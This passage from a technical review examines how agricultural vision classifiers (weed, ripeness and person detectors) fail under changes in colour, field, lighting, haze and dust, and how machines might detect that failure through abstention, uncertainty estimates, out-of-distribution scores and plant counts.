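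### Ripe tomatoes and the value of colour

A network that ignores colour could recognise purple maize, but it would be poor at judging which tomatoes are ripe. In the dataset for the tomato detector *TRD-Net*, unripe fruit is green or whitish green, half-ripe fruit is orange-red with at most 40% of its surface red, and ripe fruit is more than 40% red. *YOLO26-RipeLoc Lite* (2026), which describes a model for greenhouse harvesting, gives gloss as a second sign of ripeness. The model includes a component designed to give more weight to the features most sensitive to colour.

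Random colour shifts would damage the training of a model that uses colour to judge ripeness. *GAE-YOLO* defines ripe tomatoes as those with hues from 330° through 0° to 20°, and unripe ones as those from 50° to 100°. If a program shifts a ripe tomato's hue from 10° to 70° and keeps its label, the model trains on a green tomato labelled "ripe". Developers can still use small shifts that imitate changes in daylight, as long as they don't move a fruit's hue into another class's range.

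A network that ignores colour can lose much of its accuracy when colour helps define the classes. Lengyel and colleagues tested networks on coloured digits in 30 classes, one for each combination of ten digits and three colours, with very few training images for some classes. A standard network scored 71.6% and an equivariant one 91.4%. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale, accuracy fell to 24.2%. Even a network that recognised every digit could expect only 33%, because it would have to guess the colour. In a second experiment, the task was to name the digit, and colour was only a clue. The equivariant network did better when each digit kept close to its usual hue, but the invariant one did better when the standard deviation of the hues was about 48° or more.

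A harvesting robot could find tomatoes with a model trained on strong colour shifts, so that it relies less on colour, and then judge ripeness by measuring the hue inside each detected box. GAE-YOLO already measures ripeness inside the detector's boxes, although its detector still uses colour. A maize robot could likewise use one model to identify the crop and another to detect cold stress, but it would have to run both models.

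### Images from the new field

The remedies described so far require the developer to anticipate the change. *Domain adaptation* instead uses images from the place where the machine will work (target images). The unsupervised form trains on the original labelled images (source images) together with unlabelled target images. Because nobody has to label the new images, it is attractive when a machine starts work in a new field.

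*On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) compares two unsupervised methods with a small amount of labelling. In *adversarial alignment*, an extra classifier is trained to identify which field a picture came from, using the detector's features. Training also adjusts those features to make the classifier fail, which makes the features from both fields more similar. In *self-distillation*, a slowly changing copy of the detector labels images from the new field, and the detector trains on those labels, including any that are wrong.

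The team used drone photographs of soybean and cotton fields in the same region of Mississippi, taken from about 7.6 metres up and cut into tiles of 640 × 640 pixels. They also used two public collections, CoFly-WeedDB (taken from a low-flying drone) and CottonWeedDet12 (taken from the ground). Each detector had only one class, "weed". The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, at a required overlap of 0.5.

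| Trained on → used on | No adaptation | Better unsupervised method | 5 labelled target images | 25 labelled target images | All target images | Trained on the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CottonWeedDet12 → soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| CoFly-WeedDB → soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
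| Soybean → cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 | 37.4 |

Using five labelled tiles scored 16 to 31 points higher on soybean than the better unsupervised method. Unsupervised adaptation lowered the best detector's score from 57.8 to 50.3, and adversarial alignment lowered it further, to 42.8. Unsupervised adaptation did help a detector trained on soybean and used on CottonWeedDet12, where self-distillation raised the score from 18.8 to 36.9. Prabhakar and colleagues used the default settings, and careful tuning might have produced better results. But a grower without labels would have trouble tuning the method, because they couldn't tell whether a new setting had helped.

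A few labels do not always help much. On cotton, 25 labelled tiles raised the soybean-trained detector's score only from 7.5 to 9.4. Even a detector trained on all the cotton images reached only 37.4, so the task itself was hard. All the detectors were also trained with strong augmentation and random erasing, yet most still scored in single digits on a new field before adaptation.

A grower would have to label more than the 5 or 25 tiles, because for every method except the unadapted detector, the researchers chose the best stage of training by its score on labelled validation images from the target field. With only five tiles, the result also depended heavily on which tiles were used, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points for the cotton-trained detector and 15.3 for the one trained on CoFly-WeedDB.

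Adapting with a few labelled local images also worked well for the peach networks and for WeedNet, as described earlier, so this adaptation method has the best support from farm images. The labelled images still have to show the condition the classifier will face, so someone would have to label new ones after a cold night.

### Adapting while the machine works

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a classifier's answers as images arrive, without labels or a separate round of training. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such methods on CLIP and sorts them by what each one changes.

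Some methods change a small set of adjustable numbers. For each picture, the program makes many altered copies, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the numbers to make the combined answer more definite. It measures indecision by entropy:

H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ]

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Other methods leave the model unchanged but store features or statistics from earlier pictures and compare new pictures with them. The simplest methods only combine the model's answers for several altered copies of a picture.

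Lowering entropy can make a classifier more certain of a mistake. The toy classifier gave the purple maize seedling an output of 0.45 for maize and 0.55 for weed, and lowering the entropy pushes the weed output towards 1. The methods therefore help only if the classifier's confident answers are usually right. They usually were on general benchmarks, where CLIP's accuracy rose by several points.

| | CLIP unchanged | Best method | Gain in points |
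|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts (four ImageNet variants) | 57.2 | 63.0 (TPS) | 5.8 |
| Specialised classes, such as car models and flowers | 63.8 | 69.4 (OnZeta) | 5.6 |
| Computed corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 25.5 | 35.0 (DeYO) | 9.5 |

A different method did best on each kind of shift. TPS, which slightly changes the numbers that represent each caption, came first on the natural shifts. On corruptions it gained only 1.9 points, and on a set of cat and dog breeds it lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 80.7%. The benchmarks contain no farm machines, and a grower can't know in advance whether a change in appearance will resemble a natural shift or a corruption.

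Lasting changes to the model can also make it much less accurate. Huang and colleagues tested a method called TPT, which normally resets the model after every picture, but let its changes accumulate. Accuracy was good for the first 500 pictures, fell below 10% within about 2,000, and ended at around 3%. Early mistakes changed the model in ways that caused more mistakes. A robot that classifies each plant separately would reach 2,000 plants after about 25 pictures, at CornWeed's average of 79 plants per picture.

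Many methods are also slow for a moving machine. TPT took 0.35 seconds per image and TPS 0.21, while methods that don't adjust the model mostly took 0.10 to 0.15. A method that generates extra pictures with a diffusion model took 21 seconds. Raising TPT's adjustment steps from 1 to 20 improved accuracy only from 52.0% to 56.1% and multiplied the running time by 15.

A robot's pictures may also arrive grouped by class, with almost nothing but maize along one stretch of row and a dense patch of thistles on the next. When the researchers grouped pictures this way, most methods performed about as well as unchanged CLIP, and they became worse as the grouping grew stronger. Adaptive batch normalisation, which lowered accuracy in Paul's rice experiments, has a similar problem. In the day–night test, Lengyel and colleagues found that a version of it improved accuracy at night, but they note that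 it relies on large batches with the classes evenly represented.

### Infrared, depth and controlled light

A near-infrared sensor can supply information that stays the same when leaves turn purple. Near-infrared light has wavelengths just beyond visible red. Healthy leaves reflect much of it because the cells and air spaces inside them scatter it and their pigments absorb very little. Anthocyanin absorbs mainly green light, so a purple leaf should remain bright in the near infrared. Bare soil usually reflects only slightly more near-infrared than red light.

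A common index, the NDVI (normalised difference vegetation index), compares the two bands:

NDVI = (NIR − R) / (NIR + R)

where NIR and R are the shares of near-infrared and red light that a surface reflects. These values are invented but realistic.

| | Red | Near infrared | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green leaf | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Purpled leaf | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Soil | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

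A threshold of 0.4 separates both leaves from the soil, which no threshold on the excess green index could do. A caterpillar hole is still correctly classified as soil. But maize and weeds are both bright in the near infrared, so this method detects plants but can't tell which are weeds. Using spectra to tell species apart is harder, as fieldwork with the conifer-clearing machine showed.

Depth cameras measure height, which doesn't depend on pigment. A stereo camera compares the views through two lenses, and a nearer point shifts more between them:

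shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between lenses / distance to the point

Beldek and colleagues mounted their camera about 61.5 cm above the fruit. At that height, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 5.5 cm apart, the ground shifts by 89.4 pixels between the two images, and a leaf 3 cm above it shifts by 94.0. A leaf 1 cm above the ground shifts only 1.5 pixels more than the ground, so small errors can hide young seedlings. Clods of soil can be as tall as seedlings, and depth alone doesn't separate a maize seedling from a weed of the same height.

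Sunlight also interferes with many depth cameras. *Autonomous Apple Fruitlet Sizing and Growth Rate Tracking using Computer Vision* (2022) notes that cameras that combine colour and depth perform inconsistently as the light changes. According to *Depth Ranging Performance Evaluation and Improvement for RGB-D Cameras* (2020), researchers have dealt with this by controlling the light. One team blocked the sun in an apple orchard with an opaque tarpaulin and lit the trees with LED lamps, and another recorded maize at night.

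A flash can also keep an image's brightness nearly constant in daylight if the exposure is short enough. Suppose sunlight contributes 100 units of brightness per millisecond and a flash delivers 500 units in a tenth of a millisecond. With a 10-millisecond exposure, the total is 1,500 units, and a cloud that halves the sunlight cuts that total by a third. With an exposure of a tenth of a millisecond, the total is 510 units, and the same cloud cuts it by only 1%.

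The vine-pruning robot described in *Bumblebee* (2021) uses this method. Its pictures from different times of day were on average 90% similar on a standard measure of image structure. The apple researchers used a hand-held version of the camera, and their pictures from midnight and noon looked alike. Both results show that the pictures were consistent, but not how many more buds or apples a detector found because of the flash.

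Flash equipment adds weight and complexity. The robot in *Hefty* (Guri, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which photographs insects on soybean plants, needed a high-voltage supply and another battery for its flash, and its camera had to stay far enough from the leaves to avoid overexposed pictures. Being too far away is also a problem, because the light from a flash weakens with the square of the distance (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Seeing Far in the Dark with Patterned Flash*).

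Under a lamp 60 cm above the ground, a leaf at a height of 30 cm receives about four times as much light as the soil because it is half as far from the lamp. If that overexposes the leaf, its red, green and blue values all approach the maximum and it looks white in the picture. A weeding machine can limit the problem with a hood and a fixed camera height, but a picking arm that reaches into a tree has no fixed distance to its target. A hood and a fixed camera height don't help with seedlings that have turned purple from cold, because the plants themselves have changed colour.

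## Can a machine notice that its classifier has become unreliable?

Developers can't prepare a classifier for every change, so a machine also needs a way to detect when the classifier's answers have become doubtful. It can check the classifier's confidence about a single plant, how much a picture differs from the training images, or the estimated accuracy over a batch of pictures. None of these checks needs labels from the new field.

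### Abstaining on doubtful plants

A *selective classifier* answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The usual measure of confidence is the largest softmax value. A higher threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of cases the classifier answers, and normally raises its accuracy on those cases.

| Threshold | Plants answered | Mistakes | Accuracy on answered plants | Accuracy with perfect ranking |
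|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 950 | 76 | 92% | 94.7% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 54 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 14 | 98% | 100% |

The last column is for a classifier that is more confident about every correct answer than about any mistake. It could classify 900 plants without error. At a higher coverage c, it would make some mistakes, and its accuracy would be 0.9/c.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real accuracy and this ideal (6 points at 90% coverage in the example) to five sources. Some pictures are ambiguous even for the best classifier, and some networks are too simple for the task. Confidence may rank mistakes above correct answers. A small test set makes the threshold and the measured accuracy uncertain. The last source combines imperfect training with distribution shift.

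Better *calibration*, meaning closer agreement between confidence and how often the model is right, does little to reduce the gap. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number. With only two classes, such as crop and weed, this never changes the order of plants by confidence, so at any coverage the machine abstains on the same plants. With more classes, the order can change slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on everyday photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change the order.

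Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure works less well if the images differ from its training data. Accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as Rabanser and Papernot added stronger corruptions to photographs, and also when they used tissue images from a new hospital. They describe classifiers in this state as "over-confidently wrong".

The colour-heavy toy classifier shows how this can happen. Its score was 4 · greenness + 2 · shape − 3, and a healthy seedling had a shape value of 0.8. If the robot abstains when confidence is below 0.75, it abstains on seedlings with a greenness between about 0.08 and 0.62, which includes the purple seedling at 0.3. But if greenness drops to 0, the score is −1.4 and the classifier labels the seedling a weed with a confidence of 0.80. Confidence increases with distance from the boundary between the classes, so it is low when a moderate change brings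 a seedling near the boundary and rises again when a larger change moves the seedling well past it.

Some methods offer guarantees about error rates. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate among accepted images. *WeedNet* instead uses conformal prediction, which lists every species whose softmax value exceeds a cut-off, in this case 0.097. The lists were meant to contain the right species 95% of the time and did so 94.7% of the time. A long list is a sign that the classifier is uncertain. Both guarantees assume that new images come from the same source as the images used to set the threshold, and *ShiftGuard* explicitly doesn't extend its guarantees to shifted data. A supplier who set the threshold on green maize therefore can't promise the same error rate on purple maize.

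### Asking the same network several times

A network can also produce several answers for one picture. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the program runs the network repeatedly, switching off a different random part each time. If five passes give a pixel maize values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.56, which is much less confident than the 0.9 from the first pass alone.

Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues tested this on maize in *WeedsGalore* (2025). They labelled 156 drone images from a field near Potsdam, Germany, and trained segmentation models to separate maize, weeds and background. They applied the models to a second field in the same area, photographed in another year and at a later growth stage. The table gives overlap scores in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0 to 1. The ranges in the first two rows cover models that used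 ordinary colour images and models that also used two bands beyond visible red.

| | Maize | Weeds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original field, ordinary model | 67.9–72.9 | 72.1–77.3 | 0.005–0.006 |
| Original field, with dropout | 69.3–73.9 | 72.2–76.5 | 0.002–0.004 |
| New field, ordinary model | 35.7 | 54.8 | 0.129 |
| New field, with dropout | 50.4 | 57.3 | 0.089 |

Dropout improved the maize score by almost 15 points on the new field, compared with about one point on the original. It also reduced calibration error on the new field by nearly a third, but the error was still more than 20 times as large as on the original field. A threshold chosen on the original field would therefore have been unreliable on the new one.

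The new field has six labelled patches covering 90 square metres in total, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came from averaging the passes or from training with dropout. Models that Celikkan and colleagues trained on other public datasets did worse. One trained on drone images of sugar beet scored 30.8% on maize, and one trained on hand-held photographs that included maize scored 0%.

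The dropout model missed many maize plants where weeds covered the ground completely, but its uncertainty was also very high there. Celikkan and colleagues suggest that a machine could use this uncertainty to decide not to spray. They support the idea with example pictures but don't count how many maize plants it would save.

A method that looks well calibrated in ordinary tests can fail badly when the images change. *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on images of sweet peppers from a glasshouse. One method, DDU, needs only a single pass through the model and measures how closely an image's features match those of the training images. It had the lowest calibration error on familiar images, 0.0019. When the researchers blurred, darkened, rotated or otherwise altered the images, its calibration worsened faster than that of any other method.

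In Farag and colleagues' significance test, an ensemble of complete networks had an average calibration error of 0.020, compared with 0.030 for their own method, which combines several small sets of extra weights. This contradicts their claim that the new method is the best calibrated under shift. The new method does need far less storage, which may still matter on a robot.

### When a picture looks unfamiliar

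An unfamiliar-input detector scores how unusual each picture is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually measure such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Low softmax confidence is an obvious score to use, but the softmax discards useful information. Raw scores of 8 and 1 give almost the same softmax values as raw scores of 2 and −5, because only the difference counts. The *energy* score keeps their size:

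E = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

It is about −8 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and higher values suggest an unfamiliar picture.

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested both scores on a ResNet-18 that classifies apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The unfamiliar pictures showed cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC.

| | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
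|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, same network | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Energy, after fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

For the last row, Shah fine-tuned the network to give high energy to 1,600 varied pictures that contained none of its classes. This lowered accuracy on apple leaves by about one point. Without fine-tuning, energy made almost no difference, although Shah calls it a meaningful improvement. The softmax result for flowers is uncertain, because the paper later reports 0.58 instead of 0.415. The two figures add up to almost 1, so one of them may come from a reversed score. With either figure, softmax confidence hardly separated flowers from leaves.

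The original network held information that could separate them. When Shah compared each picture's features with those of the five most similar training images, AUROC on flowers was 0.81 with the original network and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

A car in an apple orchard is an easy case in one respect, because everyone agrees the alarm should sound. Purple maize is harder because it looks unfamiliar, but the robot should still accept it as maize. *Full-spectrum detection*, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) defines it, applies this principle to everyday photographs, so a detector makes a mistake if it rejects a photograph of a dog because it is blurry. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the best detectors of the time relied too heavily on appearance and could easily reject such pictures.

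*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes another standard, *failure detection*, which doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting a changed picture that the classifier would have got wrong. Suppose a grower has 1,000 seedlings that have turned purple, and the classifier still recognises 700 of them. A detector that reacts only to colour might reject 90% of each group, which is 630 seedlings the classifier recognises and 270 it doesn't.

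| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | 630 | 70 |
| **Classifier wrong** | 270 | 30 |

All 900 alarms count as mistakes under the full-spectrum standard. Under failure detection, 270 of them are useful because they stop the robot from killing maize. The other 630 interrupt the work needlessly, and the robot still kills 30 seedlings. The detector picks up the effects of the cold but doesn't distinguish the plants the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

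A detector that works from the classifier's own features could also miss the danger. A classifier that relies on colour may compute much the same features for a purple maize seedling as for a reddish weed, so the detector would find nothing unusual. Shah did not test apple leaves with a changed appearance, because alterations stronger than those already used in training made the leaves unrecognisable. *WeedNet* reports an AUROC of 0.958 for its energy-based detector, but that score measures how well the detector spots foreign objects, and is weak evidence that it would flag purple crops.

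Which score works best also depends on what is unfamiliar about the images. Farag and colleagues tested their pepper model on pictures of tomatoes from a glasshouse and cauliflowers from an open field. A score based on the model's overall indecision separated the cauliflower pictures from peppers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), while a score based on disagreement between versions of the model did little better than chance (0.588). For tomatoes, the disagreement score did better (0.959 against 0.892). Even the indecision score couldn't pick out the plants within the cauliflower pictures (0.41), so it could be used to stop a whole machine but not to choose which sprayer nozzle to close.

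### Estimating accuracy over a batch

It may be enough for a machine to detect that accuracy has dropped across the field, even if it can't identify which plants the classifier gets wrong. One simple method uses labelled images from before the change to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier was right on 90% of those images, the threshold is the confidence level it exceeded on 90% of them, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 75% of this morning's images, its estimated accuracy is 75%. Another method compares the answers of several trained networks, on the assumption that they agree less often when they make more mistakes.

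In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

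| Dataset | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (computed corruptions) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| FMoW (satellite images, new times and regions) | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
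| TerraInc (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |

The methods worked well on computer-generated corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but much less reliably on natural changes. The wildlife cameras are probably the closest to farm cameras, since they photograph living things outdoors in places the training images didn't cover. No method was effective on either set.

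CelebA, the dataset with few blond men, may be the most useful comparison for purple maize. Models trained on it relied on a shortcut and confidently classified blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimates failed because of this overconfidence. A maize classifier that uses greenness as a shortcut could be just as confident about its mistakes, and the confidence method would then count many of the decisions that killed seedlings as correct.

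Rank correlation also shows only whether a method can pick the best of many models on one set of images, while a grower has one model and wants to know how well it performs today. A method could rank every model correctly and still estimate each one's accuracy 20 points too high. The tests of the method by Li, Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, did measure the size of its errors.

### Counting the plants that should be there

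A grower can check the classifier's plant count against the number of seeds sown in the row. Celikkan and colleagues' first field had maize every 20 cm, so 20 metres of row should hold 100 plants. If the model finds only 60, either the stand is thin or the model is missing plants.

If 95% of the seeds emerge and the classifier recognises 96% of the plants, it should find about 91 plants for every 100 seeds sown. The check can also work on much shorter stretches, such as four metres of row with 20 seeds, where the classifier should find about 18 plants. If each seed's result were independent of its neighbours', a count of 12 or fewer would occur by chance about once in 6,000 stretches. With rows 70 cm apart, a hectare has nearly 3,600 such stretches, so a robot that stopped at every such count would stop needlessly about once every 1.6 hectares. It would stop more often in practice, because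 missing plants often occur together, for instance where birds have dug up seeds or the planter has jammed.

The positions of the missing plants help to identify the cause. If there is bare soil where maize should stand, the seeds probably failed, but if the robot finds plants there that it labels as weeds, spaced 20 cm apart in a straight line, the classifier is probably wrong. Positions also reveal errors that cancel out in the total, such as 40 missed maize plants and 40 weeds labelled as maize. The sugar beet system described earlier used crop spacing to improve its classifications, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether sowing counts can be used to detect a failing classifier.

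A robot that weeds as it counts plants can detect a problem with its classifier only after destroying the plants that reveal it. It could instead drive the first few metres of each field with its tools off, and repeat this after a cold night.

### What the machine can do next

The safest response for a laser or a hoe is to stop or leave the plants alone, because either tool destroys whatever it hits. Weeds keep growing during the delay, but it may be short if the maize soon turns green again.

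When its classifier seems unreliable, a sprayer can treat the whole strip if the crop tolerates the herbicide. This still controls the weeds, but the grower no longer saves on chemicals. If the herbicide also kills maize, spraying the whole strip would destroy a maize crop.

Yu and colleagues suggest working with people wherever predicted performance is poor, but a person can't review every doubtful plant while the robot is moving. At one metre per second, a robot passes five maize plants a second in a row sown like the Potsdam field. The labelled images of that field contain 4.6 weeds for every maize plant, so the robot would pass about 28 plants a second in total. If the classifier abstained on only 5% of them, a person would have to answer more than one question every second. It makes more sense to send the grower a few dozen pictures and ask whether the crop has changed colour.

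Requesting labels for a random sample of plants gives a more trustworthy estimate of the classifier's recall than any of the estimates made without labels. If someone labels 100 randomly chosen maize plants and the classifier has recognised 60 of them, its recall is 60%, give or take about 10 points. The sample needs to be random because a set of only the plants the classifier was least sure about would make it look worse than it is. Those plants can be useful later for fine-tuning, provided that the labeller also includes some that the classifier was confident about. Otherwise the new training images would leave out the darkest purple seedlings, which the toy classifier confidently labelled as weeds.

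## Can farm machines still detect people when conditions change?

When a classifier fails on purple maize, the grower loses some seedlings, but a similar failure can kill someone if it keeps a driverless tractor from detecting a worker. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1998 survey that found tractors were the leading source of death in farming, with run-over accidents causing nearly a quarter of the tractor deaths. Orchards matter because, according to US figures the paper also cites, specialty crops such as fruit account for 49% of the country's hired farm labour but take up less than 1% of its farmland.

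Farm workers' appearance changes a lot as they crouch, climb ladders and change jackets, and branches, dust or fog can hide them. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can find an object in the machine's path. But on its own it can't tell a person from tall weeds that the machine should drive over, so most of the research uses cameras.

### People among fruit trees

Pezzementi and colleagues built their dataset at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). Between 2013 and 2015, they filmed 11 people in an orange grove in Florida and an apple orchard in Pennsylvania. A tractor or pickup truck carried a pair of cameras on its roof at about 8 km/h. The resulting benchmark has 76,662 images that contain a person and 19,262 that don't.

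The people stood, crouched, walked towards the vehicle and stepped out in front of it. For the most dangerous situations, such as falling into the row or lying across it, the team used a mannequin. These scenes and those with people on ladders form the "unusual" postures group, which makes up about one-sixth of the apple images and one-seventeenth of the orange images.

Annotators drew a box around the visible part of each person and recorded how much of the body was hidden. People were partly hidden more often in the orange grove, because the foliage reaches the ground and tall weeds grow in the drainage channels between the rows. When less than 30% of a person was visible, even human observers often needed the neighbouring frames to find them, so the team left those images out of the main score and reported them separately.

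All videos of the same person in the same outfit went into either the training set or the test set, which avoids the leakage that inflated several scores on plant images. The test is still not very independent, because it covers only 11 people and two farms, and the apple orchard was so small that the truck had to drive down the same rows several times.

### How did detectors built for streets do?

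Pezzementi and colleagues set each detector's confidence threshold to produce nine false-alarm rates, from one per 1,000 images to one per ten. At 7.5 images a second, these rates range from about one false alarm every two minutes to nearly one a second. They also used five overlap requirements, from 0.3 to 0.7, and averaged the share of people detected across all these settings.

They compared four detectors. RPN+BF and MS-CNN were leading methods on two benchmarks of street scenes, and DetectNet was a widely used general-purpose system. The fourth, MFC, was the team's own. It examines a large area around each possible person, which may contain clues such as a shadow on the ground. The table gives the average percentage of people found.

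| | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | DetectNet | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 44.2 | 54.6 | 9.0 | 59.4 |
| More than 70% of the person visible | 52.1 | 60.7 | 10.5 | 67.3 |
| 30–70% visible | 31.8 | 40.9 | 6.1 | 47.2 |
| Less than 30% visible | 9.9 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Large in the image | 59.7 | 72.7 | 17.3 | 69.0 |
| Medium (mostly 10–20 m away) | 67.7 | 59.5 | 4.4 | 70.7 |
| Small in the image | 15.7 | 30.3 | 1.7 | 47.6 |
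| Unusual posture | 14.0 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 41.1 |

The two street detectors did reasonably well on people at medium range and badly on people who were far away, fallen or on a ladder. Those are serious weaknesses. A machine needs to detect distant people early enough to stop, and a person who has fallen may be unable to move out of the way. MFC did much better on both groups but still found fewer than half of these people on average. (The paper's text gives MFC 66% for small people, compared with 47.6% in its table, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

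Pezzementi and colleagues conclude that success on streets does not transfer directly to orchards. But they had retrained all four detectors on orchard images, so the scores show how well each design suited a hard task, not how much accuracy a detector trained only on streets would lose in an orchard.

As with the weed detectors, strict overlap requirements make these detectors look worse than they would be in use, because a poorly fitting box can count as a miss even though the tractor would stop. In orchards, Tabor, Pezzementi and colleagues (2015), in *People in the weeds*, found that the amount of overlap required strongly affected measured performance. With a permissive requirement, three quite different detectors performed about equally well. A detector that misses a person in one image may also find them in the next, a fraction of a second later, though neighbouring images often share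 the same problem.

The comparison between the two orchards is the closest the study comes to testing changed conditions. The table shows MFC's scores after training on different sets of images.

| Trained on | Tested on oranges | Tested on apples |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| Apples | 41.9 | 61.1 |
| Both | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Both, plus street scenes | 56.5 | 62.9 |

Detectors trained in one orchard and tested in the other scored 10 points lower on oranges and almost 18 points lower on apples than detectors trained and tested in the same orchard. Besides the trees, the vehicle, camera height, weeds and mix of postures also differed between the orchards. The detector trained on oranges found only 13.0% of people in unusual postures, while the one trained on apples, where such postures made up a larger share of the images, found 37.6%. Training on both orchards gave the best results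 in each, and adding street scenes slightly lowered them. As with weeds and peach leaves, images from the place where the system would be used helped more than a larger collection from elsewhere.

Colour may make people easier to detect in summer than later in the year. Pezzementi and colleagues point out that orchard backgrounds are mostly green and brown, while people's clothes can be any colour, so people often stand out. A detector that learned to rely on this contrast could do worse when a worker in a brown jacket stands in front of bare branches. The team notes that loss of leaves can change the colours and textures of the whole scene and how much of a person is hidden. They filmed in different seasons but did not report scores by season.

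### Haze and blur that depend on distance

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested several person detectors on altered images in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018) and extended the work in *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (2021). Some of the alterations were common ones that ignore distance from the camera. For haze and defocus, the team also built versions that use the distance to each point, obtained from stereo images.

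Distance matters because haze hides far objects more than near ones. The usual model for haze is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where J is a point's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the haze, d the distance and β the thickness of the haze. The value t is the share of the object's light that gets through.

Suppose a worker has a brightness of 60 and the leaves just behind have a brightness of 100, a difference of 40. With β at 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light gets through at 10 m, which shrinks the difference to about 24. At 40 m, 14% gets through and the difference is about 5. A program that adds fog without distance data has to fade workers at both distances equally, which makes the near one too hard to detect or the far one too easy. The fog in ImageNet-C has this limitation because ordinary photographs contain no distance data.

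Defocus also varies with distance. For a simple lens focused at distance s, the width of the blur at distance d is proportional to |d − s| / d. If the lens is focused at 10 m, a worker at 5 m is twice as blurred as one at 20 m. Blurring the whole image by the same amount does not reproduce this difference.

Pezzementi and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change in an image caused a catastrophic drop in performance in some cases. They measured the drop by how many false alarms a user would have to accept to keep detecting the same person. If haze lowers the detector's confidence in that person, the user has to lower the detection threshold, and the detector then mistakes more tree trunks and shadows for people.

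In an invented example, a detector finds a worker with a confidence of 0.95 in clear air. A threshold of 0.95 produces one false alarm per 10,000 images, or one every 22 minutes at 7.5 images a second. In light haze, the confidence drops to 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 to keep detecting the worker produces one false alarm per ten images, so the tractor would stop needlessly every 1.3 seconds. Detecting the worker in haze therefore requires a false-alarm rate 1,000 times higher than in clear air.

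In the worst examples in *Putting image manipulations in context*, the false alarm rate rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A 100,000-fold increase would take the hypothetical detector from one false alarm per 10,000 images to ten per image, and it could then not detect the worker at any usable threshold.

The team selected these examples because they showed the largest changes for one detector, MS-CNN, under moderate blur and haze. They show that a small change can hide a person from the detector, but not how often this happens. As in ImageNet-C, each altered image has an unaltered original, so it is clear that the alteration caused the change in detection. In some cases, the team could use a detector's results on the simpler alterations to predict its results on the distance-based ones. A developer who has only single-camera images can therefore learn something useful by testing with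 ordinary blur and haze.

### Dust behind the harrow

Farm machines raise dust, which changes how their surroundings look. For *RB-Dust*, Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023) photographed dust on a farm in Bavaria during the dry August of 2022. The view from a camera on a moving tractor keeps changing, which makes it hard to match photographs taken with and without dust. The team therefore hung a camera from a boom about 4 m above the ground and drove a second tractor underneath, pulling a disc harrow at about 15 km/h.

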